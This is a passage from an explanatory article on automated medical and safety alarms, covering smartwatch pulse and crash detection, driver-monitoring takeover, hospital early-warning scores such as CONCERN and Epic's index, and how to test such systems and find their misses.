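The American Heart Association requires defibrillators to have a specificity of more than 99% for normal rhythms, according to *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal*. A shock to a heart that is beating normally could cause the rhythm it is meant to stop. Missing a rhythm that needs a shock is less harmful than it sounds, because the bystander continues CPR and the device checks again about two minutes later.

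Existing devices come close to these goals or exceed them. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* reports a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of at least 99.3% during actual resuscitations. Even if only one rhythm in 20 were shockable, a device with those rates would have a PPV of about 88%. Nobody has set separate goals for children, so *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of cardiac arrests in children, judged devices by the general goals.

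The device can also get better evidence by telling people to stop touching the patient. In the study of artifact removal, a commercial algorithm recognized every example of ventricular fibrillation in clean recordings, but only 72% in recordings with added interference from chest compressions. Pausing compressions for a few seconds harms the patient, so engineers are trying to filter out the interference instead.

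An insulin pump can act on weaker evidence. Too much insulin lowers blood sugar until a person becomes confused or unconscious, often while asleep. Some pumps with a glucose sensor therefore stop delivering insulin before that happens. Tandem's Basal-IQ software, for instance, stops delivery if it forecasts a glucose level below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes, or if the level is already below 70. It resumes delivery when glucose begins to rise.

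Suppose four blood sugar readings taken five minutes apart are 125, 118, 111 and 104. None is low, but at this rate the level would reach 62 in half an hour, so the pump pauses insulin. If the forecast is wrong, the person misses a little insulin and their blood sugar may run slightly high for a while. Waking them to ask permission would often do more harm than a mistaken pause, which is easy to reverse.

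### A watch that checks before it calls

A smartwatch that calls an ambulance by mistake uses up a public service, so its designers have good reason to involve the wearer first. In Google's loss-of-pulse feature, the watch goes through these steps, described by Shah and Sunshine and in the instructions for use, Google's *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025):

1. The sensors pick up a sudden, large drop in the pulse signal while the arm is still.
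2. A learned detector estimates the probability that the pulse has stopped.
3. The watch shines a stronger light into the skin and uses extra sensors to look for a weak pulse.
4. It vibrates and shows a message for 15 seconds. A tap, a movement of the arm or a returning pulse ends the alarm.
5. It sounds a loud alarm for another 20 seconds. Moving the wrist no longer cancels the call, so the wearer has to tap the screen.
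6. It calls emergency services and plays a message with the wearer's location.

The two check-ins take 35 seconds. If each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by 7–10%, this delay lowers it by about 4–6% for a person in cardiac arrest. But the check-ins prevent nearly all mistaken calls. In one study, the watch checked in 16 times and responsive users cleared 15 of the alarms, leaving one mistaken call instead of 16. The delay seems well justified for a device that millions of people may wear.

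The published error rates are uncertain. Google's instructions give a sensitivity of 69.3% for simulated arrests, or 64.5% after adjusting for how the watch performs when the wearer collapses. They also report one false call in 7.75 years of wear, nearly three times Shah and colleagues' published rate of one in 21.67 years. But each of these false-call rates is based on a single call, and one call in 7.75 years is compatible with a true rate from about one every 17 months to one every 300 years. In May 2026, according to UniSR's *Loss of Pulse* (2026), Sunshine said that false alarms had been rarer since the launch than in the earlier studies, but gave no figures.

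Evidence from real arrests is even scarcer. Van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch* that developers have mostly used simulated or deliberately induced arrests. Their own report describes one patient, whose spontaneous arrest came at the end of life. Google also doesn't intend the feature for people with coronary artery disease, heart muscle disease or unexplained fainting. These people have the highest base rate of arrest, and many of them need a medical device instead.

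Falls are harder to detect than a missing pulse, because sitting down heavily can produce much the same motion-sensor readings as a fall. *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* tested a wearable prototype on 16 older people in daily life. It detected 12 of 15 falls, but raised 0.049 false alarms per hour of use, or about one every 20 hours. Over the 15,500 hours of recordings, that would be about 760 false alarms, compared with 12 detected falls. No ambulance service could accept these alarms directly, but a wearer might tolerate being asked about once a day whether they need help.

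### Seventy-one calls from the ski slopes

A countdown prevents false emergency calls only if a safe person notices it. By default, Apple's phones and watches call emergency services after detecting a severe car crash unless the user cancels the call. KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023) reports that dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated crash calls from the county's four ski areas in one weekend in December 2022, none of them for an emergency. The phones had mistaken tumbles in the snow for car crashes, sounded an alarm, counted down for 20 seconds and called when nobody cancelled.

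Many of the skiers never noticed the alarms. Android Authority attributes this to their layers of clothing. When dispatchers called back, skiers often didn't answer because their phones were deep in their pockets. In Summit County, a deputy then had to ask ski patrollers to check the location. The dispatch center in Pitkin County, which also has four ski areas, usually had only one or two people taking calls and received 15–20 of these alarms a day. Since dispatchers handle calls in the order they arrive, a false alarm could delay help for someone with a real emergency.

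By mid-January the Summit County center was receiving 185 false calls from Apple devices in a week, about twice its normal number of total calls, according to Entrepreneur. Apple said software updates had reduced the error rate, but smartwatches still make mistaken calls. In December 2025, Elkhorn Media Group's *Walla Walla smartwatch users* (2025) reported a warning from dispatchers in Washington State that skiing, weightlifting and even using power tools could trigger them.

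The feature also detected real crashes. In Vail, two phones reported a crash at the same moment, and both owners had been in one. The crash detector's main fault was that its designers had tested it on car crashes and ordinary driving, then left it on while people skied. If a phone had detected that it was on a ski slope, it could have required stronger evidence or waited longer for the owner to answer.

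The same problem could arise at home with the man in the armchair. If he takes out his hearing aids for a nap, he won't hear a spoken question, and his silence will look like unconsciousness. His system should therefore use other signals as well as a voice, such as a lamp and a vibrating wristband.

### Putting a person in between

The system can also send the alarm to someone whose job is to find out what happened. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* covers 216 older people in the Czech Republic whose devices were linked to a monitoring center. The center received 4,409 alarms and had to intervene in 732 of them (16.6%). More than half of all the alarms were accidental, and 508 were tests. If every alarm had gone straight to an ambulance service, crews would have received about five needless calls for each one that required intervention.

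Most of those alarms came from people pressing a button, so a seemingly deliberate human signal isn't proof of danger either. The same is true in cars. In the UK, new models must include eCall, which calls 999 when a crash sets off the airbags or when somebody presses an SOS button. *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (RAC Foundation, 2025) reports that about three-quarters of the button calls in 2024 were false, compared with about a third of the automatic ones. Drivers pressed the button by mistake, and dealers pressed it to demonstrate it. Airbags are a better trigger than the button because they rarely open for no reason.

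A human check requires paid staff and takes minutes. It suits a possible infection, or a suicidal message like those OpenAI's reviewers read before the company alerts a Trusted Contact. It is usually too slow for cardiac arrest, unless the person checking can send an ambulance while still asking questions.

### Cars that stop for the driver

A car with an unconscious driver becomes more dangerous every second that it continues, so it can't spend long asking. Euro NCAP, the organization that gives new cars in Europe their safety stars, now awards points for cars that take over. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) allows a car to treat a driver as unresponsive if their eyes have been closed for at least six seconds, or if they don't look back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning. For a driver whose eyes close and stay closed, the steps are:

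| Time since the eyes closed | Response |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | The car counts the driver as asleep and gives an urgent warning |
| 6 seconds | The car counts the driver as unresponsive and gives a distinct warning |
| 11 seconds at the latest | The car takes over steering and speed, and begins its emergency function |

The emergency function keeps the car in its lane and away from the traffic ahead while slowing it to a stop, or at least to below 10 km/h. It may also steer toward a slower lane or the hard shoulder. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 370 meters in the 11 seconds before the function has to start, so a manufacturer that can recognize an unconscious driver sooner may start it earlier.

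The protocol also gives credit for a response between warning and taking over. When a driver is merely distracted, the car can set its collision warning or automatic braking to trigger at least 200 milliseconds earlier. This has no effect unless there is an obstacle, so a mistaken judgment about the driver does little harm. Similarly, a home system could take readings more often when the man seems unwell, without disturbing him.

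These are conditions for points in a voluntary rating, not legal requirements, and the unresponsive-driver function earns only 2 of the 25 points for driver monitoring. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) requires only one check of the function, in which a test driver keeps their eyes shut for at least 13 seconds or stares at their lap for at least 14. A single check can show that the function works once, but not how often it would miss a real collapse or stop a car for no reason. Testers do note needless warnings on public roads, and Euro NCAP can withhold points if drivers would find them intolerable.

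Unlike a home alarm, the car doesn't need a diagnosis, because slowing down is the right response whether the driver has fainted, fallen asleep or had a stroke. But the emergency function ends when the driver responds, and a driver with diabetes whose blood sugar is falling may look up at the warning, take the wheel and drive on, confused, for another ten minutes.

### What a question does to the numbers

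A check-in is a second test that the system runs only on people the first test has flagged. In the example of 10,000 people watched for a day, the alarm caught 9 of 10 emergencies and raised 100 false alarms. Suppose the system asks each of these 109 people whether they are all right before it calls anybody. If 95 of the 100 safe people answer "I'm fine", and so does one of the 9 people in danger, then 8 real alarms and 5 false ones remain, and the PPV rises from 8% to 62%.

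Asking the question misses one person in danger and prevents 95 false calls. This is worthwhile if catching an emergency is worth fewer than 95 false calls, which means any threshold above about 1%. Asking is clearly worthwhile before calling an ambulance, where the threshold is 21%. The threshold for calling a nurse from down the corridor is only about 1%, so asking is hardly worthwhile and the nurse might as well look in.

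Those figures depend on who can answer, so the table adds two less favorable cases. In one, half of the safe people are like the skiers and don't notice the question. In the other, five of the nine people in danger have a slow illness and say they are fine.

| Case | Real alarms left | False alarms left | PPV | Emergencies caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 9 | 100 | 8% | 9 |
| Nearly everyone safe answers, and one person in danger does | 8 | 5 | 62% | 8 |
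| Half of the safe people don't notice | 8 | 50 | 14% | 8 |
| Five people with a slow illness say they are fine | 4 | 5 | 44% | 4 |

The last row is the most worrying because a company could easily mistake it for success. The system misses six emergencies out of ten instead of one, but its PPV is more than five times as high as without the question, and it makes 95 fewer false calls.

### People who can still answer

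Shah and Sunshine's check-in is safe because a person without a pulse can't respond purposefully, so an answer rules out the emergency that the watch is looking for. An answer doesn't rule out sepsis, because a patient can talk for hours or days while getting worse. The same is true of slow bleeding, carbon monoxide poisoning and a paracetamol overdose.

Suppose 90% of people with early sepsis would say they were fine, as would 95% of safe people. If the man's readings put his chance of sepsis at 7% before the question, the answer "I'm fine" lowers it only to about 6.7%. If the threshold for calling his daughter is 5%, the system should still call her. A designer who copies the watch's rule and cancels the alarm whenever he answers is treating very weak evidence as decisive.

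He may also misjudge how ill he is, as many sepsis survivors did, and the infection can cause confusion. A spoken question may rouse him and briefly hide failing breathing, as nurses' visits can with patients taking opioids. The system should record his breathing before it speaks and check it again once he has settled.

It would be better to ask him what day it is and when he last had a drink, because he has to be reasonably alert to answer, while he can mumble "okay" half asleep. New confusion scores three points on NEWS2, so a wrong answer from a man who usually knows the date is a serious sign. A wrong answer means much less if he has dementia, so the system would need to compare his answers with his usual ones.

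The safest rule is that an answer should cancel only the emergencies it rules out. "I'm fine" can end the countdown for a stopped heart, but it should not reset the running total of his breathing rate. Slow illnesses leave time to keep monitoring. In the last row of the table, 95 safe people and 5 ill ones gave reassuring answers. Suppose the system monitors them all for another hour, and the readings settle in 80 of the safe people but in none of the ill. A nurse would then phone the other 20, including the 5 who are ill. All nine people in danger would get help, counting the four who never answered. There would also be 5 needless emergency calls and 15 needless calls from a nurse.

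The main objection is that this ignores what the man says, and he may soon stop using a device that phones his daughter after he has told it he is fine. But he may be mistaken about his health when he says "I'm fine." If he says "I know I'm ill, and I don't want anyone called," he is making a decision. The system should respect that decision if he is alert and understands what he is refusing, within whatever limits he agreed to when he was well. It could still offer to ask again in an hour.

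For his system, the responses might look like this. The times are illustrative, and doctors would have to set them.

| What the sensors find | Immediate response | What stops the next step | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pulse and no movement | Loud alarm and vibration for 35 seconds | A purposeful movement or an answer | Ambulance |
| 8 or fewer breaths a minute | Ambulance, and a loud alarm to wake him | Nothing he says; the crew or a clinician decides | The door unlocks for the crew |
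| A sudden drop to the floor | Spoken question, lamp and vibration for 60 seconds | An answer, and getting up within ten minutes | His daughter, or an ambulance if he stays silent |
| Breathing rate drifting upward for hours | Questions about the day and his symptoms, and readings every ten minutes | Readings that return to his usual level, or an informed refusal | His daughter or a nurse, within the hour |

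## Testing whether the system finds and saves people

Nobody yet knows whether a system that followed the response table above would keep the man in the armchair alive. It could miss his sepsis, or it could detect it and alert a daughter who doesn't know what to do. Developers can find the misses in recorded data, but they need a trial to learn whether the alerts help. They therefore need several tests, and it makes sense to run the cheap and harmless ones first.

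| Test | What the developers do | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Score old cases hour by hour, using only what the system would have known at the time | Inputs that give away the answer |
| A new site | Run the same model on another hospital's patients or in other homes | Dependence on local habits |
| Silent running | Score live patients but show nobody the results | Late or missing data, and more alarms than expected |
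| A trial with outcomes | Give the alarms to some wards or homes, chosen at random | Accurate alarms that help nobody |
| Tracking misses | Trace every bad outcome back to what the system did | Emergencies that raised no alarm |

Tests on past records go wrong when developers don't account for the time each piece of data became available. If a nurse takes blood at 8 a.m. and the result arrives at 10, a prediction made at 9 can't use it, even if the record lists the result under 8.

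*A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013) shows that a system can raise more false alarms in live use than in testing. Researchers at a St. Louis hospital built a model to predict transfers to intensive care and tested it on one 24-hour window per past patient. For patients who went to intensive care, the window ended two hours before the transfer, a moment that nobody on a live ward can identify. In this test, 2.4% of safe patients triggered a false alarm (a specificity of 97.6%). In live use, the software rescored patients whenever new data arrived, and a single high score during the stay triggered an alert. The share of safe patients with a false alarm rose to 10.4% (a specificity of 89.6%). Repeated scoring probably explains much of the increase, though the patients may also have changed.

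Developers often don't test their systems at a new site. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* cites a review of early warning scores in which only 3 of 29 studies had tested their model on a separate database.

Silent running can take a year. Duke University's hospitals checked a deterioration model on live patients throughout 2024 before turning it on in May 2025, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. This test can also reveal software faults. A system needs a separate check that scores are still arriving, because a crashed server raises no false alarms.

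### A score built from nurses' worry

CONCERN, the warning score based on nurses' charting, provides the best evidence that an alarm can save lives. Nurses may notice that a patient is paler or slightly less alert before the vital signs change much. They record these concerns, but other staff rarely read the notes, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*.

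The model looks for nurses doing more than the routine requires. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives the example of a nurse who takes vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy is every six. Another nurse might withhold a drug that slows the heart because the patient's pulse is near 60 instead of the usual 90. Every hour, the software turns the past day's entries into a green, yellow or red icon, which nurses and doctors see in their patient list when they log in.

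CONCERN deliberately relies on nurses' suspicions, whereas Epic's first sepsis model partly reflected doctors' own. Relying on nurses' suspicions is useful because it alerts doctors who may not know that a nurse is worried.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested the score in four hospitals in the northeastern United States (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025). They randomly assigned 37 units to display the icon and 37 to continue without it. Policies on when to call for help stayed the same. The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems and covered 60,893 stays. The table counts each stay once, by whichever of these events came first.

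| First event | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) |
| Discharge alive, with none of the above | 30,754 (93.1%) | 25,521 (91.6%) |

After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar factors, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more frequent.

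A transfer can mean either that a patient deteriorated or that staff responded in time, so an effective alarm can increase transfers. An evaluator who had only the transfer figures would have concluded that CONCERN made patients worse. Combining deaths and transfers, as many hospital labels do, would have hidden most of the benefit. The combined rate was 2.1% with CONCERN and 2.3% without it.

A patient who died after moving to intensive care counts as a transfer rather than a death in this table, so CONCERN could in principle have lowered its count of deaths by moving dying patients there sooner. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. Even if all 58 extra transfers had ended in death, they would explain less than half of the difference in deaths. Sepsis and cardiac arrest were also less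 common with CONCERN, so those categories probably don't include many extra deaths.

In *Influence of the CONCERN Early Warning System on Unanticipated ICU Transfers*, Lee, Cato and colleagues followed 1,013 hospital stays with unanticipated ICU transfers and found that fewer patients from wards using CONCERN died afterward. This is reassuring, but the death rate after transfer would also fall if CONCERN led doctors to transfer patients who were less seriously ill, even if nobody's chances improved.

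The trial's estimate of how much CONCERN shortens hospital stays has also shrunk. Rossetti and colleagues first reported 11.2%, but *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected figure of about 4%. CONCERN's developers also ran the trial, partly during the pandemic, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

Nurses' charting patterns and ordinary clinical data seem to contain different information. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) predicted cardiac arrest and death 12 hours ahead. The F-measure, which combines sensitivity and PPV into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.16 with clinical data, 0.19 with charting patterns and 0.25 with both.

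The man in the armchair has no nurse, so his system can't use CONCERN. The closest equivalent might be his daughter's behavior. If she usually phones on Sundays and has phoned three times since breakfast, she may be worried about something his wristband hasn't measured.

### Epic's index in New Jersey

Epic's Deterioration Index did worse than a free scoring table in the comparison by Edelson and colleagues. Yet deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after 11 New Jersey hospitals began sending the index's alerts to their rapid response teams, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients.

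*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes software that recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and notifies the rapid response team directly by phone when the score is above 60. It sends no notification if the patient already has intensive or comfort care, or if a rapid response or sepsis alert occurred within the past six hours.

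With a direct alert, a warning doesn't depend on a nurse noticing a number on a screen, deciding that it matters and persuading somebody to come. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The team may have treated more patients on the ward before they needed intensive care.

The extra visits probably can't account for the whole fall in deaths, though. Per 100 high-risk stays, there were about 12 more calls and 4.5 fewer deaths, so about one in three extra calls would have had to save a life, which seems implausibly high. Teams may also have reached other patients sooner. The hospitals had also trained their staff and added alerts to the electronic record, and the researchers credit the combination of changes.

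A before-and-after study can't separate these effects from anything else that changed. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, warn that simultaneous events can badly distort such comparisons. In New Jersey, the odds of death fell by 24% based on the raw death rates, but by 18% after adjustment for risk. The records therefore suggest that the later patients were somewhat less likely to die anyway.

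The high-risk group may also have changed. Suppose 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients died before the launch. If staff then recorded more abnormal readings, another 242 patients who would have survived anyway might score above 60. The death rate would drop from 23.1% to 18.6% even though no lives had been saved. Risk adjustment should remove some of this error, but only if it captures how ill those extra patients were.

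The hospitals piloted the system at one hospital and then extended it to the other ten. If they had chosen the order at random, they could have compared hospitals with and without the alerts in the same month, which would have given much stronger evidence for little extra effort. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial of this kind, called a stepped-wedge trial, for a cardiac arrest alert.

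### Patients just above and just below the line

Researchers can learn something from a system that is already running, because its threshold treats nearly identical patients differently. If alerts start at 60, a patient who scores 61 gets one and a patient who scores 59 doesn't, although they are about equally ill. A regression discontinuity study estimates how much the risk jumps at that point:

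effect of the alert = risk just above the threshold − risk just below it

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied this method to Epic's index on four general medical units of one academic hospital. An alert prompted nurses and doctors to follow a joint procedure. The main analysis included 963 of the 9,938 patients. The alert lowered the risk of an "escalation" by 10.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

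This design controls for hospital-wide changes better than the New Jersey study does, because patients on both sides of the threshold were in the same units over the same period. But the result applies only to patients near the threshold, and the interval is wide enough to include a trivial benefit.

The choice of outcome is a bigger problem. An escalation meant a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Fewer escalations could mean that early treatment kept patients stable, or that doctors already at the bedside had no reason to call the team. By the same standard, the New Jersey program might look like a failure, because its rapid response calls rose by almost half.

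Comparing answered and unanswered alerts gives much weaker evidence. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* covers 2,906 ward admissions with an alert. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of admissions where clinicians reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours, and in 2.07% of the rest. But clinicians chose whom to reassess. Also, a patient whose heart stopped 20 minutes after the alert would probably be counted as unanswered because clinicians had so little time to respond, so the answered group could have a lower arrest rate even if responding did nothing.

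### Warnings that changed nothing

The live test in St. Louis was also a randomized trial of eight wards. On four of them, the software sent each alert to the charge nurse's pager, and the nurse was supposed to assess the patient and then call a doctor or the rapid response team. On the other four, the software stored the alerts without sending them. Of the patients with alerts, 127 of 1,194 (10.6%) died on the wards with pagers and 117 of 1,159 (10.1%) died on the other wards. Patients with alerts were nearly nine times as likely to die as those without, so the model was identifying very sick people. The researchers didn't check whether the nurses called a doctor or the rapid response team.

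Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, tested screens that showed how each patient's risk was changing. An 85-bed heart ward used the screens for some groups of beds but not others. Staff had training but no rule for what to do if the risk rose. Over 10,422 visits, the display made no difference to the main outcome, a combination of death, emergency transfer to intensive care, a breathing tube, cardiac arrest and emergency surgery.

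This trial can't prove that the display was useless. Keim-Malpass and colleagues report that clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with screens, which removed those patients from the analysis. Clinicians tended to move sicker patients to the screens, which would make the patients who stayed in ordinary beds look healthier and could hide a real benefit. Their choice also suggests that they thought the screens were worth having.

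Yin and colleagues combined the most comparable randomized trials of hospital alarms. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths than with ordinary care.

| Type of system | Odds ratio for death | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.91 | 0.35–2.30 |
| Learned models | 1.22 | 0.61–2.31 |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 | 0.36–1.29 |

Every interval includes both substantial benefit and substantial harm. The analysis leaves out CONCERN, which ran partly in intensive care units, but includes the heart ward trial. No randomized trial has compared these types of system with each other.

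### What separated success from failure

Accuracy doesn't explain the pattern. Epic's index ranks patients less accurately than NEWS does, but both studies of responses to Epic's index found a benefit. The way the warning arrives doesn't explain the pattern either.

| System | Who got the warning | Expected response | Type of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Nurses and doctors, as an icon | None specified | Randomized | Fewer deaths |
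| Epic's index, New Jersey | Response team, by phone | Assess the patient | Before and after | Fewer deaths |
| Epic's index, 2024 | Nurses and doctors | Follow a joint procedure | Patients near the threshold | Fewer escalations |
| St. Louis alert | Charge nurse, by pager | Assess the patient and call a doctor | Randomized | No difference |
| Heart ward display | Ward staff, on a screen | None specified | Randomized, many patients moved | No difference |

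Whether the system sends an alert to somebody or leaves it on a screen doesn't determine whether the alert works. CONCERN worked with an icon on a screen, while the St. Louis alert failed even though it went straight to a pager.

A better explanation is that a warning helps when it gives people information they didn't have and they can treat the patient themselves. CONCERN alerted doctors that a nurse was worried. The New Jersey system alerted a critical care team to patients it had never seen. In St. Louis, the page was based mostly on vital signs the ward's own nurses had taken, and the charge nurse still had to find a doctor. A randomized trial of 15,965 patients, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), also fits this explanation. It warned physicians when a model predicted from a heart tracing that a patient was likely to die, and it met its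 primary outcome.

This explanation was devised after the results were known and rests on a handful of studies, so it could easily be wrong. Researchers could test it by keeping the detector the same and randomly varying who gets its alerts. If the explanation is right, the alert about the man in the armchair should go to a nurse who can arrange treatment as well as to his daughter.

### Three hundred emergencies without a miss

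A system that misses 10% of emergencies would still detect 20 in a row about 12% of the time (0.9<sup>20</sup>). If the man's system detects all of the first 20 real emergencies in its trial, its maker might advertise that it has never missed one, though it could still have a 10% miss rate.

To find how high the miss rate could plausibly be, let m be the true rate and n the number of independent emergencies. The chance of no misses is (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the upper end of the usual 95% confidence bound:

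(1 − m)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so m ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Real emergencies, none missed | Miss rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A maker who wants to show that the miss rate is below 1% needs about 300 emergencies without a miss. If the system misses one, the number rises to about 470.

A trial may need years to collect 300 emergencies. At the ordinary rate of one new sepsis case per 56,000 adults a day, a trial in the homes of 10,000 adults would record about 65 cases a year and take more than four and a half years to reach 300. If the participants had ten times the usual risk, it would take under six months. The cases must also be independent. If a few people fall repeatedly in the same rooms, the maker can collect 300 falls but learn little about anybody else.

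Most detectors in this field miss far more than 1% of emergencies, so their makers have the easier task of estimating the miss rate. If a system misses 30%, a sample of 300 emergencies is enough to estimate that rate to within about five percentage points.

Showing that alarms save lives takes many more people, because most patients survive either way. Yin and colleagues calculate that a comparison of continuous monitoring with ordinary care needs 8,262 participants to detect a 20% relative fall in deaths, but the trials they could combine had 927 in total.

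### Finding the misses that raised no alarm

A team that reviews only alarms will never find the people the system missed. It has to start with deaths, cardiac arrests, hospital admissions and late diagnoses, and check what the system did beforehand. In St. Louis, 512 of the 870 patients who went to intensive care had never triggered an alert, and neither had 206 of the 450 who died. Some of those deaths may have been expected or impossible to prevent, so a clinician has to read each case.

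The reviewer should also record why the system raised no alarm. If the score was just under the threshold, a lower threshold might help. If the wristband was in a drawer, the system needs to detect missing data. If every reading was normal, no change to the software will help, and the man needs a different sensor.

Hospitals usually know when a patient has died, but the maker of a home device may not. In its records, a customer who died can look like one who cancelled. Makers therefore need permission to check hospital and death records, and they should call the family when a device stops sending data. Families can also report emergencies that ended well because somebody else noticed in time.

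Random checks of quiet days rarely find the remaining misses when emergencies are rare. In the example of 10,000 people watched for a day, the system raised 109 alarms and missed one emergency among the other 9,891 people. A reviewer who checked 300 of those people at random would have a 3% chance of finding it. If the reviewer found nothing, the 3 ÷ n rule would still allow for up to about 99 missed emergencies.

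Reviewers should therefore concentrate on quiet days that look suspicious, including days with scores just below the threshold, days when another detector such as NEWS2 would have raised an alarm, and days when a relative called a doctor. A small random sample is still worthwhile because it could reveal a kind of emergency that the system always scores low.

Clinicians can also check the scores against patients' charts. Columbia University reports that at a rural hospital, CONCERN's score agreed with an expert's reading of the chart for 97% of 265 patients. The charts of the other eight or so patients are the most worth studying.

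Tests also need to track how long it takes for someone to respond to a warning. Columbia describes 54 patients with sepsis whose CONCERN score had risen before an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Counting alarms alone would make all 54 successes, but patients transferred sooner were more likely to survive, and nobody transferred more than 36 hours after the rise survived. The group is small and doctors decided when to transfer each patient, so the 36 hours shouldn't become a rule.

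### How a working system spoils its own data

When a system saves a patient, the harm that would have labeled that patient as in danger never happens. The system can also change its own inputs. A nurse who learns that extra checks turn CONCERN's icon red might add checks to get a doctor's attention. Rossetti's team planned to update the model every three months for this reason, but found no need to after an interim check.

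One remedy is to label patients by how doctors assess them before treatment can change the outcome. According to Medical Xpress (2024), intensive care physicians at Mount Sinai in New York visit the 15 patients with the highest scores each day, and their assessments become the standard for retraining the model. An alarm can then count as correct if the physicians judge the patient to be in danger, even if treatment works.

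But if the physicians see only the patients with the 15 highest scores, the model never gets data on the patients it wrongly rated as safe. The hospital could add three patients with low scores to each day's list, and hide all the scores until the physicians had made up their minds so that they would be less likely to simply agree with the model. This would add a few visits a day.

Some records must also show what happens without the alarm. A trial can supply these by withholding alerts on some wards, as in the Mount Sinai study, where the software generated alerts on those wards but didn't send them (Medical Economics, 2024). After the trial, it would be wrong to withhold alarms that clearly save lives. Withholding some alarms right at the threshold is easier to justify, because calling and not calling are equally good there by the designers' own values. If the family has agreed, a system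 with a 5% threshold could randomly choose whether to phone the daughter when the estimated risk is between 4.5% and 5.5%. It would still call for every higher risk, and keep monitoring him in case his risk rose.
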